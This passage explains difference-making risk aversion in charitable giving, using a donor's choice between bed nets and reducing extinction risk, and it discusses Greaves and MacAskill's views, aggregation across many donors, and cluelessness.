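Some donors also care about whether they themselves make a difference. A donor with $10 million can save about 2,000 people with bed nets. Suppose she could instead lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 400,000, which would save 20,000 people on average but would almost certainly achieve nothing. Choosing nets for that reason is called difference-making risk aversion. Wanting to avoid bad outcomes for the world is a different kind of risk aversion, and Greaves and MacAskill think it gives people more reason to guard against catastrophe.

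If a thousand donors face this choice and all of them pick nets, they save 2 million people. If they all picked the other option instead, and their effects added up, they would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 400, saving 20 million people on average. By picking nets, each donor avoids feeling that she wasted her money, but everyone faces the greater risk. The estimate that each donor could reduce the risk by 1 in 400,000 is a guess, though, and a donor who distrusts it can choose nets even if she has no special aversion to making no difference. And if Greaves is right about cluelessness, even the donor who picks nets can be confident only of the difference she makes in the near term.
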